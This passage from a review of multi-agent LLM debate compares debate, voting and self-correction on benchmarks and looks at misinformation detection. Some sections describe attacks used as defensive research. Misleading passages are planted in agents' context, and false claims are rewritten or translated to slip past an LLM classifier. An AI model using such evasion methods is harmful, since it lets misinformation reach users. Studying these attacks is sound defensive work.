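They also found that whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts the final answer from an agent's reply. With the extraction rules from Du and colleagues, Qwen scored 67.0% on GSM8K with voting and 75.3% with debate. When the prompt required a fixed format for the answer, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Debate may therefore have beaten voting in some early experiments because the program failed to extract correct answers from replies. The test used a different model from the original experiments, so it cannot show how much of their gain came from extraction errors.

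### Five published designs against simple prompts

*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more elaborate designs do better. It compared five published debate methods with a single step-by-step answer on nine sets of knowledge, mathematics and programming questions, using four models and about six calls per question for debate. Each method was significantly better than the single answer in at most a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and question set.

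The following results are for GPT-4o-mini, in percent. "Free debate" is the symmetric design of Du and colleagues, and "assigned sides" is the design of Liang and colleagues.

| Test | Direct answer | Step by step | Self-consistency | Free debate | Assigned sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.3 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 62.8 | 60.5 |
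| CommonsenseQA | 79.5 | 82.9 | 83.8 | 80.7 | 68.1 |
| GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.6 | 95.7 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| MATH, competition problems | 71.7 | 72.9 | 74.0 | 75.4 | 51.9 |

On MMLU, both debates compare well with a direct answer but poorly with a step-by-step one, which shows how a weak baseline can make debate seem effective. With GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency beats the five methods in 32 of 35 comparisons. These exclude the programming tests, because a vote needs a single correct answer. When Zhang and colleagues increased the budgets, self-consistency benefited well from the extra tokens, while the debates either did not improve steadily or stayed behind.

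The comparison is somewhat unfair to free debate, because self-consistency uses prompts that request step-by-step reasoning and the free debate prompts did not. Adding the request improved free debate. The design with assigned sides already included it, so a missing request doesn't explain that design's poor results. It never did significantly better than a single step-by-step answer, and it did worse than a direct answer on three of the five tests in the table.

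One of the paper's transcripts shows how debate can change answers without improving them. Three agents have to name the feeling of somebody having fun. Two choose "pleasure" and one chooses "laughter". After reading one another's answers, the two switch to "laughter" and the third switches to "pleasure". The majority answer has changed, though no agent has offered new information or found an error.

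Debate between mixed models did no better than one call to the stronger model, although Zhang and colleagues saw more promise in mixing. When each agent's reply came at random from GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, free debate averaged 76.7% over the nine tests. GPT-4o-mini alone averages 77.0% with step-by-step prompting. The mixed debate did beat the 72.5% reported for step-by-step answers, but that figure is the mean of the two models.

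### Revising alone

A vote over first answers controls for the number of attempts but not for the chance to revise, which debaters also get. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore compared three groups of ten agents, with every agent answering, revising twice and then voting. In the debate group, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and short explanations. In the isolated self-correction group, each agent saw only its own previous answer. Agents in the third group read explanations of unrelated problems, which controls for the longer prompt.

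GSM-Hard is a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard covers five difficult subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Accuracy is in percent, and the last column counts tokens read and written per problem:

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated explanations | Tokens, debate / self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
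| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 18,240 / 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 23,816 / 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 17,809 / 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 17,401 / 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 / 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 18,723 / 7,009 |

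On GSM-Hard, debate between Qwen agents more than doubles the accuracy of a single answer, but agents that never communicate do slightly better with less than a third of the computation. Self-correction scores higher than debate in all six rows of the table, although the two differences for Llama could be due to chance.

The worst case for debate was Ministral on GSM-Hard, where debate scored 20.7% and self-correction scored 48.3%. After reading the other agents' answers, agents abandoned a right answer 70% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 10.7% of the time. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that in 56% of the cases that self-correction solved and debate did not, most of the debaters had been right before the debate started.

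Settings such as the limit on reply length can exaggerate such failures. In a first run on MMLU-Hard, replies were limited to 350 tokens, and by the last round 82% of Ministral's debate replies were cut off before giving an answer. Debate trailed self-correction by 26 points in that run, but by only three when the limit was 1,024 tokens. The 350-token limit also applied to GSM-Hard, but fewer than 1% of answers there were unreadable, so cut-off replies cannot explain the worst case. The prompts also asked for at most four lines of reasoning, which may have left agents with little to support their answers.

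The damage seen with the other models largely disappeared with a model trained to reason at length, which changed its answers far less often. Ten copies of Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode scored 90% on MMLU-Hard after a debate, 87% after self-correction and 86% with a vote over their first answers. Debate's small lead did not hold on GSM-Hard, where it scored slightly worse than both.

### When the extra agents pay off

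Debate does better in Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and varied the number of samples, agents and rounds. They measured cost as estimated running time, including the time it takes to move the model's weights out of memory. With up to about 20 times the cost of one step-by-step answer, the best settings scored as follows:

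| Method | Best setting | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | – | 64.3 |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 68.7 |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0 |
| Mixture of agents | 5 models, 4 layers | 71.4 |

In a mixture of agents, several copies of the model propose answers, further layers of copies combine the proposals, and a last copy writes the final answer. The best result thus came from a method without debate, in which agents build on one another's work but do not argue over rounds or remember earlier exchanges.

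The ranking depends on the amount of computation and on how it is divided between agents and rounds in a debate. Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples. Debates with more agents than rounds were more efficient than self-consistency. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more agents. Debate's lead over self-consistency is small. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly three points. Picking the best of many settings on the same questions also favours methods with more settings.

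*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a less favourable result for 23 smaller models. Debates with three agents and three rounds beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. The advantage disappeared on every task when debate was compared with a vote over nine independent samples. Almost all the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. In a separate test with mixed teams, average accuracy was 84.6% after one round, 87.2% after two and no higher after five.

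Stronger models may have less to gain from debate. *PACE* cites work by Kim and colleagues on 260 set-ups in which agents use tools. The benefit of using several agents shrank as a single agent's accuracy rose, and became a loss above roughly 45%. This threshold is unlikely to be general, because most of those systems may have little in common with a debate over a label, and Wunderlich and colleagues found gains at accuracies well above it.

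### A reply: the instructions are at fault

Chen and colleagues accept that the usual debates often lose to a single model, but blame the agents' instructions. They argue that agents assigned opposing sides try to win, and that agents told to seek consensus drop useful disagreements. In their alternative, ColMAD, they instruct two debaters to help a judge find the truth. Each debater should supply points the other has missed, concede what the other gets right, state its confidence and look for flaws in its own claims. A program checks that quotations match the source exactly, as in Khan and colleagues' experiments.

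The task was to find mistakes in GPT-4's responses. In one of three subtasks, GPT-4 had judged whether evidence supported a claim, which makes it the closest of these matched tests to fact-checking. The main measure is F2, or 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall), which gives recall more weight than F1 does. These are averages over ten runs, in percent, with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B as the debaters:

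| Method | Fact verification | All three subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 82.3 | 77.3 |
| Opposed sides | 63.8 | 62.1 |
| Consensus-seeking | 83.4 | 82.1 |
| Collaborative (ColMAD) | 85.1 | 83.5 |

ColMAD beat the better single model by 2.6 points overall, and extra computation does not seem to explain the difference. At about 14,700 tokens per item, ColMAD also beat self-consistency with 14 samples from either model. The fairest baseline is a vote that pools samples from both models, because ColMAD's debaters are different models. That vote levelled off at an F2 of about 82, and ColMAD outperformed a pooled vote of 28 calls.

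This is good evidence that a debate can beat a matched baseline, but the choice of F2 matters. In single runs on fact verification, there was hardly any gain in F1, which weights precision and recall equally. ColMAD scored 75.1% with GPT-4o-mini as judge and 77.4% with Llama, compared with 75.8% and 76.9% for the same models alone. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the scores imply that ColMAD found 94% of the mistakes, compared with 88% for the model alone, but that the share of warnings that were justified was 63% instead of 66%. An editor who wants to miss nothing would accept the extra false warnings, but they would be a problem for a platform that deletes posts automatically.

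The advantage also depends on the debate partner and the task. When GPT-4o-mini debated the much weaker Mistral Small, ColMAD reached an F2 of 79.4%, below the 81.0% GPT-4o-mini reached alone. On GSM8K, ColMAD with smaller models did no better than repeated sampling from one of those models. It solved six of 30 harder competition problems, while the best single model solved four, a difference too small to mean much.

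### From quiz questions to misinformation

Most of these comparisons use identical agents that can change their answers during debate, on questions with one agreed answer. They are strong evidence against adding such debate between copies of one small model to a mathematics or knowledge test. Misinformation checking differs from these tests in ways that could favour either debate or a single model.

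Voting should help less with news claims than with arithmetic, since there are only two labels and a misconception can lead the model to choose the wrong one most often. In the only two-option task that Choi and colleagues tested, voting added one point for Qwen, compared with 17.6 points in arithmetic. This fits, although every method scored close to 50% on that task, which could be guessing. Smaller gains from voting would not make debate effective, but voting's large advantage over debate in arithmetic may not recur with news claims.

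Debate with assigned sides has done poorly in tests matched for computation. The design of Liang and colleagues did badly in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, and opposed sides scored about 19 points below the best single model in the table from Chen and colleagues. Neither test included the expert profiles, separate stages or five scoring dimensions that helped Debate-to-Detect. These features could make up for the weakness of fixed sides, but only a matched test on news claims would show whether they do. In the closest test so far, by Pavlíček and colleagues, added roles did no better than a vote.

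There is slightly more evidence for professional roles without fixed sides. Choi and colleagues gave their agents profiles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On professional medicine questions, free debate scored 84.2% after two rounds and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On GSM8K, where the profiles included a mathematician and a lawyer, voting scored 93.7% and debate 80.3%. At most, profiles seem to help when the knowledge they suggest fits the question.

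If debaters can search Wikipedia, a fair comparison gives the single model the same passages as well as the same number of tokens. This includes misleading passages, since a single model that has seen fewer of them will look more robust than it is. None of the results here apply to debates in which the judge lacks a document that the debaters have, such as a story, because sampling the judge more times cannot supply the document's contents.

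### Debating only the contested cases

If debate helps on some items and harms others, a system could save most of the computation by debating selectively. Wunderlich and colleagues found that extra computation, whatever the method, improved accuracy little on easy questions. Using 15 to 20 times the computation of a single answer raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy questions and 9.0 points on hard ones.

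The simplest signal for when to debate is disagreement. ColMAD skips the debate when its two models give the same first answer. The models disagreed on roughly 25% to 40% of items, depending on the pair, so ColMAD skipped the debate on most items. Adding the same rule improved the debate with opposed sides, but that debate still did worse than ColMAD.

*HCP-MAD* (2026) also reserves debate for unresolved questions, and adds a rule that ends the debate if two agents keep swapping answers, as in the example about fun. The question then goes to a further stage. Having more than two debaters gave similar accuracy but used many more tokens.

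Disagreement shows where the model is unsure, but not where a debate would help. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) tested a controller that uses only three votes to decide whether to start a debate. The controller could identify cases in which debate was safe, but not those in which it was useful. With equal token limits, debate beat voting only slightly on average, because its wins and losses largely cancelled out.

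Shared misconceptions are also a problem for any rule of this kind. The model from the start of this section has learned something false about every fifth post. Three samples from it agree on 64 of 100 posts, and about 15 of those shared labels are wrong. Those errors would go through without a debate, and they are about half as many as the 30 a single sample makes.

Other signals may catch some of them. One agent can write a critique of its own answer, and a small classifier can look for signs of hesitation in the wording. That still depends on the model's wording showing doubt, and a model may repeat a misconception without hedging. In fact-checking, a system can instead check whether the retrieved sources disagree. ED2D labels the passages it retrieves, so it could easily be set to start a debate only when they conflict with one another or with the model's first answer. For the liquor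 post, a page from a health authority would trigger a debate even if every sample had answered "real". The rule would fail if the search returned only pages that repeat the rumour, because the sources and the model would then agree on the wrong label.

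## How debates respond to false context and peer pressure

When a search returns only pages that repeat a rumour, the debaters have to argue from false context. Becker and colleagues tested how false context affects debates in which every agent is trying to answer correctly. They gave a misleading passage to one, two or all three agents and compared the debate with separate answers from the same model, given the same exposure to the passage.

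### Misleading passages for some of the agents

The MINT collection has 1,142 questions and 10,278 misleading passages. The questions come from three older test sets. In WinoGrande, the task is to choose which of two options fills a blank in a sentence. In ETHICS, it is to judge whether most people would find an action ethical, and in Complex Web Questions (CWQ), it is to answer factual questions without being given options. Llama 3.3 70B wrote one plain false statement for each question and then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda.

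One question is which country bordering Vietnam has the calling code 855, and the answer is Cambodia. The false statement is that the country with code 856 has a cultural exchange programme with Vietnam, and that this leads tourists to confuse dialling codes. The statement points towards Laos, whose code is 856, without naming it.

The style of the passage had little effect, changing a single agent's odds of an error by at most about a third. Singh and colleagues found that style had large effects, but they rewrote the news article that the model had to judge, while Becker and colleagues rewrote extra information supplied with a question.

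Some of the passages are barely misleading, so two other models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, checked which ones supported a wrong answer. The debate results cover only plain statements that both models confirmed, which left 98 questions from CWQ, 114 from ETHICS and 183 from WinoGrande. This selection favours the most harmful passages. On ETHICS, the confirmed statements lowered a single agent's accuracy by 57 to 81 points, while the other statements lowered it by 14 to 27. The two checking models were also debaters in the experiments, along with Llama 3.3.

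In each debate, three copies of one model speak in a fixed order. Each agent either improves the current solution or states its agreement. The agents have no assigned sides or separate tasks and differ only in the information they have. The verdict is decided either by a vote after the third turn or by the last speaker's final answer, a rule the paper calls consensus.

The baseline takes three separate samples from the same model and uses the majority answer. It gives the passage to as many samples as there were debaters who received it, which matches the debate's exposure to false information. However, the three samples used only 900 to 4,800 tokens per question, compared with 10,000 to 50,000 for a debate.

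### One misinformed agent or several

GPT-OSS on the ETHICS questions shows the general pattern. The figures are accuracy in percent:

| Misinformed agents | Separate samples, vote | Debate, vote | Debate, last speaker decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 | 88.6 | 89.5 |
| One of three | 84.8 | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| Two of three | 38.6 | 52.6 | 51.8 |
| All three | 30.1 | 43.0 | 43.0 |

A single sample that has read the false passage scores 32.1%, and a debate with one misinformed agent scores 73.1%. Three samples that never communicate score 84.8% when only one has read the passage, because the other two outvote it, an effect Becker and colleagues call dilution. Debate loses some of this benefit because the misinformed agent can persuade the others before they vote.

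With two or three misinformed agents, a vote favours the wrong answer, and debate does better. The next table shows how many points debate with voting gained or lost against separate samples:

| Task and model | One misinformed | Two misinformed | Three misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ, Llama 3.3 | −4 | −1 | +6 |
| CWQ, GLM-4.7 | +1 | +19 | +18 |
| CWQ, GPT-OSS | 0 | +13 | +11 |
| ETHICS, Llama 3.3 | −7 | +21 | +11 |
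| ETHICS, GLM-4.7 | −7 | +21 | +24 |
| ETHICS, GPT-OSS | −12 | +14 | +13 |
| WinoGrande, Llama 3.3 | −8 | −7 | −7 |
| WinoGrande, GLM-4.7 | −2 | +14 | +5 |
| WinoGrande, GPT-OSS | −6 | +12 | +10 |

When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than voting. When a majority were misinformed, debate recovered up to 24 points, or up to 29 when the last speaker decided. Llama 3.3 on WinoGrande was an exception and did worse in debate at every level of exposure.

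It is less clear that the exchange of arguments produced these gains. Extra samples do not explain them, since on ETHICS and WinoGrande a vote among 15 misinformed samples was at most 1.5 points better than a vote among three. But the debaters could also revise their answers, and the study did not test agents that revised alone. In most of Bertalanič and Fortuna's tests, revising alone did as well as debate or better. The passage was also in a different part of the prompt, inside the description of the agent's role, which may have weakened its effect.

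The recovery was also far from complete, since a debate among three misinformed agents still scored 16 to 45 points below one uninformed sample. All the agents in a debate can be misinformed when they share search results. MAD-Sherlock, for example, puts the same summary of web pages into every agent's first prompt, so a misleading summary would leave no uninformed agents to outvote the others.

### How the wrong answer spreads

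The misinformed agent was not especially persuasive. On ETHICS, uninformed agents that disagreed with it in the first turn adopted its answer in the next turn 20% to 25% of the time. When uninformed agents disagreed with an uninformed peer, they adopted the peer's answer about half the time. That peer was usually right, which explains part of the difference.

The misinformed agent did harm by disagreeing more often. Across the three tasks, it disagreed with a given peer in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent. If it disagrees in 80 of 100 debates and persuades the peer in 22% of those, it changes the peer's answer about 18 times. An uninformed agent that disagrees in 15 debates and persuades the peer in half of them does so seven or eight times.

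Speaking order also matters, as it did in Ji's tests of fact-checking panels. Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last in each turn, but in no more than 17% when it spoke first. If the last speaker also gives the verdict, a misinformed agent in that position decides the outcome. With one misinformed agent, voting was therefore 7 to 13 points better than consensus on ETHICS for all three models. With three misinformed agents, consensus did about as well as voting or better. An operator who doesn't know how many agents are misinformed therefore can't know in advance which rule is safer.

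In five-agent debates on WinoGrande, uninformed agents seldom corrected a misinformed one. Only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. True information spread more easily than false information on this task. Giving one of three agents a true and relevant passage produced 48% to 81% of the gain from giving it to all three, whereas misinforming one agent caused 25% to 28% of the loss from misinforming all three. This difference was smaller on CWQ, and absent there for GLM-4.7.

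### A warning in the prompt

The simplest defence the team tried was a one-sentence warning in every agent's instructions that any extra information may be unreliable and should be checked against the agent's own knowledge and the task. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, by up to 18 points with voting and 28 with consensus. When only one agent had read it, the warning helped in some cases, by 6 to 10 points.

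A warning like this could also make agents reject good information. When agents were given a true passage or no passage, the warning changed accuracy under voting by −6 to +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant. But each test had fewer than 200 questions, so a small drop in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

A separate verifier agent read the debate and listed unsupported claims before the vote. This changed 2% to 25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy, and on ETHICS it lowered accuracy by seven or eight points for two of the models. Becker and colleagues point out that the verifier reported only after the agents had stated their solutions, and suggest that a defence has to be part of the discussion.

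Assigning debaters to opposing sides might protect against false context, because one debater would have to attack the false passage whatever it had read. But another would have to defend the passage, and the judge might be persuaded. The study did not test this, so its results cannot show how Debate-to-Detect or TED would respond to false context.

### Losing right answers to other agents

Agents can also mislead one another without any false document. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the weaker Mistral 7B. The groups followed the symmetric design of Du and colleagues for two rounds. The table compares a majority vote over the first answers with one after the debate, for five of the ten groups, in percent:

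| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

All ten groups lost accuracy on CommonsenseQA, seven on MMLU, and four on GSM8K. Many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and all three models are weak by current standards.

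More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told agents to maximise a payoff given only for correct answers. The instruction did not significantly reduce the switches from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them.

Counting how many answers switch from right to wrong can exaggerate the harm from debate. If 75 of 100 answers are right at the start, 75 can become wrong but only 25 can be corrected, so there may be three times as many harmful switches as helpful ones even if agents treat good and bad arguments alike. Some agents would also have changed their answers without reading anyone else's.

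Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled for both problems in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. The analysis covered 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed. Each agent answered these again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing the others' answers and reasoning.

Agents changed 37% of their answers when they only reconsidered them. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to another agent's answer when they saw the others' choices without reasons. Of these 960 switches, 295 were from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right and 316 from one wrong answer to another. When at least one peer was right, agents were about nine points more likely to adopt a correction than to give up a right answer, after adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer.

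In this experiment, peer influence did slightly more good than harm to individual answers, but it did not improve the group's verdict. A majority vote over all 4,900 questions scored 76.2% at the start and 77.35% when agents reconsidered alone. It also scored 77.35% when they read one another's full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens.

Hao and colleagues also tested how an agent's accuracy changed with the number of correct answers among its four peers. Accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A single correct peer therefore has little chance of swaying the agent against three wrong ones, even though this is where debate could improve most on a vote.

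### A decision rule that remembers first answers

Debates can counter peer pressure by making agents less likely to adopt each other's answers, but this also blocks corrections. When Hao and colleagues tried it, both harmful and helpful switches became rarer, and accuracy did not measurably improve. *FREE-MAD* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) therefore changes the decision rule as well as the instructions.

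Their prompt warns each agent that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers. The agent must identify specific errors in the others' reasoning, may not treat majority opinion as a reason to switch, and should keep its own answer when in doubt. The final answer is the one with the most points over the whole debate:

- Each agent's first answer earns 20 points.
- In later rounds, an answer loses 25 points when an agent abandons it, gains 30 when an agent newly adopts it, and gains 20 when an agent keeps it.
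- The points in later rounds are divided by the round number plus one, because agents have by then had more chance to influence one another. In the first round of debate, they count half.

Suppose four of five agents call the liquor post "fake" and one calls it "real". After one round, two agents switch to "real", so a majority vote would label the post "real" by three to two. The scoring rule keeps the label "fake", by 75 points to 60. "Fake" starts with 80 points from the first answers, loses 25 from the switches and gains 20 from the two agents that kept it. "Real" starts with 20, gains 30 from the switches and gains 10 from the agent that kept it.

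With two labels and one round, an agent that keeps its answer adds 30 points to that label's lead, while one that switches adds 7.5 to its new label's lead, a quarter as much. This is surprising because Cui and colleagues justify the weights by arguing that a switch suggests the agent has found a better answer. The rule protects a correct majority from peer pressure, but it discounts genuine corrections as heavily as switches made under that pressure.

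The team tested the prompt and the rule separately on eight sets of mathematics, logic and knowledge questions, with groups that mixed a weak and a strong model. After one round, average accuracy in percent was:

| Prompt | Majority vote | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.1 | 61.4 |
| Against conformity | 55.7 | 64.4 |

The scoring rule adds seven to nine points, while the prompt adds only two to three. But the comparison omits a vote over the first answers, which already account for most of the points. The rule may therefore only recover accuracy lost during the debate. Most of the tests also had only 80 questions.

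The prompt to resist conformity sometimes made agents find errors where there were none. In one example, which involved decoding a simple cipher, an agent given this prompt rejected a peer's correct solution, "ENCRYPTED WORD", and argued for "ENCRYPTED ENCRYPTED".

Cui and colleagues also tested FREE-MAD under an attack that stopped half the agents from receiving messages. Ordinary debates lost up to 20% of their accuracy, while FREE-MAD lost almost none. The test included no false passages or dishonest agents, so it is not evidence that FREE-MAD resists misinformation.

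### Why agents hold firm in some debates and give way in others

In the opinion debates that Qian studied, by contrast, members kept their original option in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. They switched in 4% to 5% of turns, mostly after conceding a point. Members who reported strong agreement with a peer's objection switched in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the committee, though each committee had at most 20 such cases. Members who kept disagreeing with the objection switched in at most 3.1% of cases.

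Much of the apparent conflict comes from which cases each study counted. Qian included debates in which the members agreed from the start. Hao and colleagues re-tested only the questions on which agents disagreed, about a fifth of the total. On those questions, agents changed half their answers after reading the others' reasoning. If agents would have kept their answers on the remaining questions, the rate over all 4,900 questions would be about 11%, not far from the 3% to 8% in Qian's committees. A low overall rate of change can still matter, because the changes fall on contested questions, where one or two switches can reverse a majority.

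The questions also differ. An agent can recognise a miscalculation when a peer points it out, but an opinion question has no correct answer. Qian adds that members who share a prompt and similar knowledge rarely have anything new to tell each other. In one debate, a member did switch after a peer explained how people ordinarily read the survey question, which it had not considered. The misinformed agents in MINT had information that their peers lacked, so disagreement was much more common.

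Models also vary in how often they change their answers. When they reconsidered their MMLU-Pro answers without peers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of them and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. The members in Qian's study were recent reasoning models, and stating an answer seemed to commit them to it. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, gave its chosen option a probability of 46% when it saw only the question and 93% once its own answer was part of the conversation. After a peer objected, it still chose the same option but endorsed its earlier reasoning less strongly.

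Like an exam question, a news claim has a correct label, but agents that cannot look anything up may be no more able to check it than they could an opinion. How readily they give in to peer pressure will probably depend on the model, how many peers disagree, and whether those peers have evidence the others can check. The number of changed answers is a poor measure of robustness, because a robust debate should change wrong answers and keep right ones.

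### Rewritten and translated claims

Someone who wants to get a false claim past a classifier can also rewrite the claim itself. *Toward a Safer Web* (Aldahoul and Zaki, 2025) tested this with 5,000 false and 2,000 true headlines from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. GPT-4o-mini turned each headline into a multiple-choice question beginning with "Why", a short text in one of five other languages, or an article of about 500 words. Each version came with an instruction to answer, translate or summarise it.

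The system that had to catch the false ones has several agents. A crawler collects text from web pages, a manager passes it on, and a detection agent decides whether it is false. An optional agent sorts claims by topic, and another checks that no text has been skipped. The detection agent searches a database of 5,000 known false headlines for the closest match in meaning. Llama 3.1 8B then decides whether the text and the headline make the same claim. The table shows the percentage of false items caught:

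| Form of the false claim | Llama alone | Llama with the database |
|---|---|---|
| Headline, with a question about misinformation | 53.3 | 99.8 |
| Multiple-choice question | 2.3 | 97.4 |
| French text to translate | 0 | 97.7 |
| Long article to summarise | 0 | 99.3 |

This improvement comes from the database, not from debate or web search. The database contains the same headlines from which GPT-4o-mini produced the false test items. The agents pass results along a pipeline and never argue about a claim, so the system is not a debate under the definition used by Motger and colleagues. The crawler only fetches the text to be checked and does not look for evidence.

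The last three rows also exaggerate the gain. Llama on its own was told to answer, translate or summarise, but the researchers counted a success only if it refused. A model can correctly translate a sentence that it would identify as false if asked. The first row is a fairer comparison, because both versions had to judge the headline. On true headlines in the same test, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 85.3%.

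The results show that matching by meaning can recognise a known rumour after translation or heavy rewriting. If the liquor claim were in the database, the system would probably catch a Hindi version of it. But it labels anything without a match as factual, so a new rumour would usually pass. It also flagged about 13% of the true claims in French. If 100 of 1,000 French posts repeated known rumours, it would catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag about 115 of the other posts.

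Debaters could draw evidence from such a database. To test whether debate helps against rewritten claims, researchers would have to give a group of debaters and a single model the same rewritten texts and database matches. Aldahoul and Zaki did not make that comparison.

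## What is lost when an image is argued over in words

A database of known rumours would probably miss the captioned photograph of the liquor queue, because the error lies in the conflict between the month in the caption and the short sleeves in the picture. Whether a debate can find that conflict depends on who sees the photograph, and there are three common arrangements:

- Image withheld: no agent sees the photograph. Debate-to-Detect works this way, since it reads only text.
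- Image described: one vision-language model describes the photograph, and the other agents argue about the description. In WISE, o1-mini and Phi-4 reviewed picture puzzles like this.
- Image shared: every agent sees the photograph, but the agents send one another only words, as in MAD-Sherlock's symmetric debate.

Some systems mix these arrangements. If the debaters see the photograph but the judge reads only the transcript, the judge still depends on a description.

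### A case that only the photograph can settle

Suppose every post in a test pairs a photograph of a flood in one of two towns, A or B, with a caption that names one of them. The post is misleading exactly when the caption names the wrong town. Whichever town the caption names, the photograph is equally likely to show either.

If no agent sees the photograph, the debaters can discuss town A's river, its weather that week and the tone of the caption. None of this depends on which town is in the picture, so the debate would go the same way for a genuine post as for a misleading one. Its accuracy stays at 50% however many rounds it runs, and a larger model or a better judge makes no difference. Real captions usually contain some hints, such as a flood reported in a desert town, and a text-only debate can use them to do better than chance.

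Now suppose one agent describes the photograph, and the description includes the detail that decides the label, such as a recognisable bridge, with probability q. If the detail is included, the debaters get the label right. Otherwise they guess and are right half the time. Their accuracy is q + (1 − q)/2, which is 75% if q is 0.5 and 90% if q is 0.8.

The formula assumes that the description is never wrong. If the description points to the wrong town with probability e, accuracy falls to q + (1 − q − e)/2. With q at 0.7, an error rate of 20% lowers the achievable accuracy from 85% to 75%.

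The formula also does not distinguish between the kinds of error the debaters make. When the detail is missing, the caption and the description both look plausible, so agents may well answer "genuine" instead of guessing. On a balanced test this gives the same accuracy, but every error is a misleading post labeled genuine. With q at 0.8, the system would raise no false alarms and miss 20% of the misleading posts.

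An inequality from information theory covers the general case:

I(Y; T | C) ≤ I(Y; D | C) ≤ I(Y; V | C)

Here Y is the correct label, C the caption, V the photograph, D the description and T the transcript. I(Y; T | C) is the number of bits of information the transcript gives about the label to someone who already knows the caption. In the flood example, the photograph gives one bit, because it turns an even guess into certainty. An error-free description gives q bits on average, and a debate about the description cannot give more. If the agents have neither the photograph nor a description, the transcript gives zero bits.

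This is the data processing inequality that Tran and Kiela applied to messages between agents. It applies only if the description is the debaters' only source of information about the photograph. An image search like MAD-Sherlock's provides another source, because the web pages it finds may state where the picture was taken.

The inequality sets no such ceiling when every agent sees the photograph. Each agent then answers from V and T together, which contain at least as much information about the label as V alone. In the flood example, the debate could then reach 100%. If it falls short, the agents have overlooked the detail, misread it or talked one another out of it. A message can help without containing the evidence, since "look at what people are wearing" may be enough to make another agent check the picture again.

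### What descriptions leave out

In practice, the size of q depends on the describer and what it knows about the task. *RAVEN* (2026), a paper on visual memory for navigation, notes that a model may describe chicken thighs as "meat in a refrigerator", which makes a later search for chicken thighs fail. Like "a queue outside a liquor shop", the description is accurate but too general for the question.

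Many questions need less visual detail. *SMMBench* (2026) uses questions whose evidence is spread over conversations, documents and images. Replacing the images with captions lowered scores measurably, but much less than removing the conversations and documents did. Much of the evidence in that test is in the text, whereas judging an out-of-context post always requires comparing its text with the picture.

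Shahdloo, Sardari and Salvaris (2026), in *Latent-Lens*, measured the loss when a small vision-language model passes what it sees to a small text-only model. They compared ordinary words with a direct transfer of the first model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it computes internally. They trained the text-only model to use whichever kind of message it received. CLEVR consists of computer-generated scenes with questions about counting, position and attributes, and GQA asks about real photographs. Accuracy is in percent:

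| What the text-only model receives | CLEVR | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 42.4 | 46.2 |
| The vision model's reply in words | 58.3 | 61.8 |
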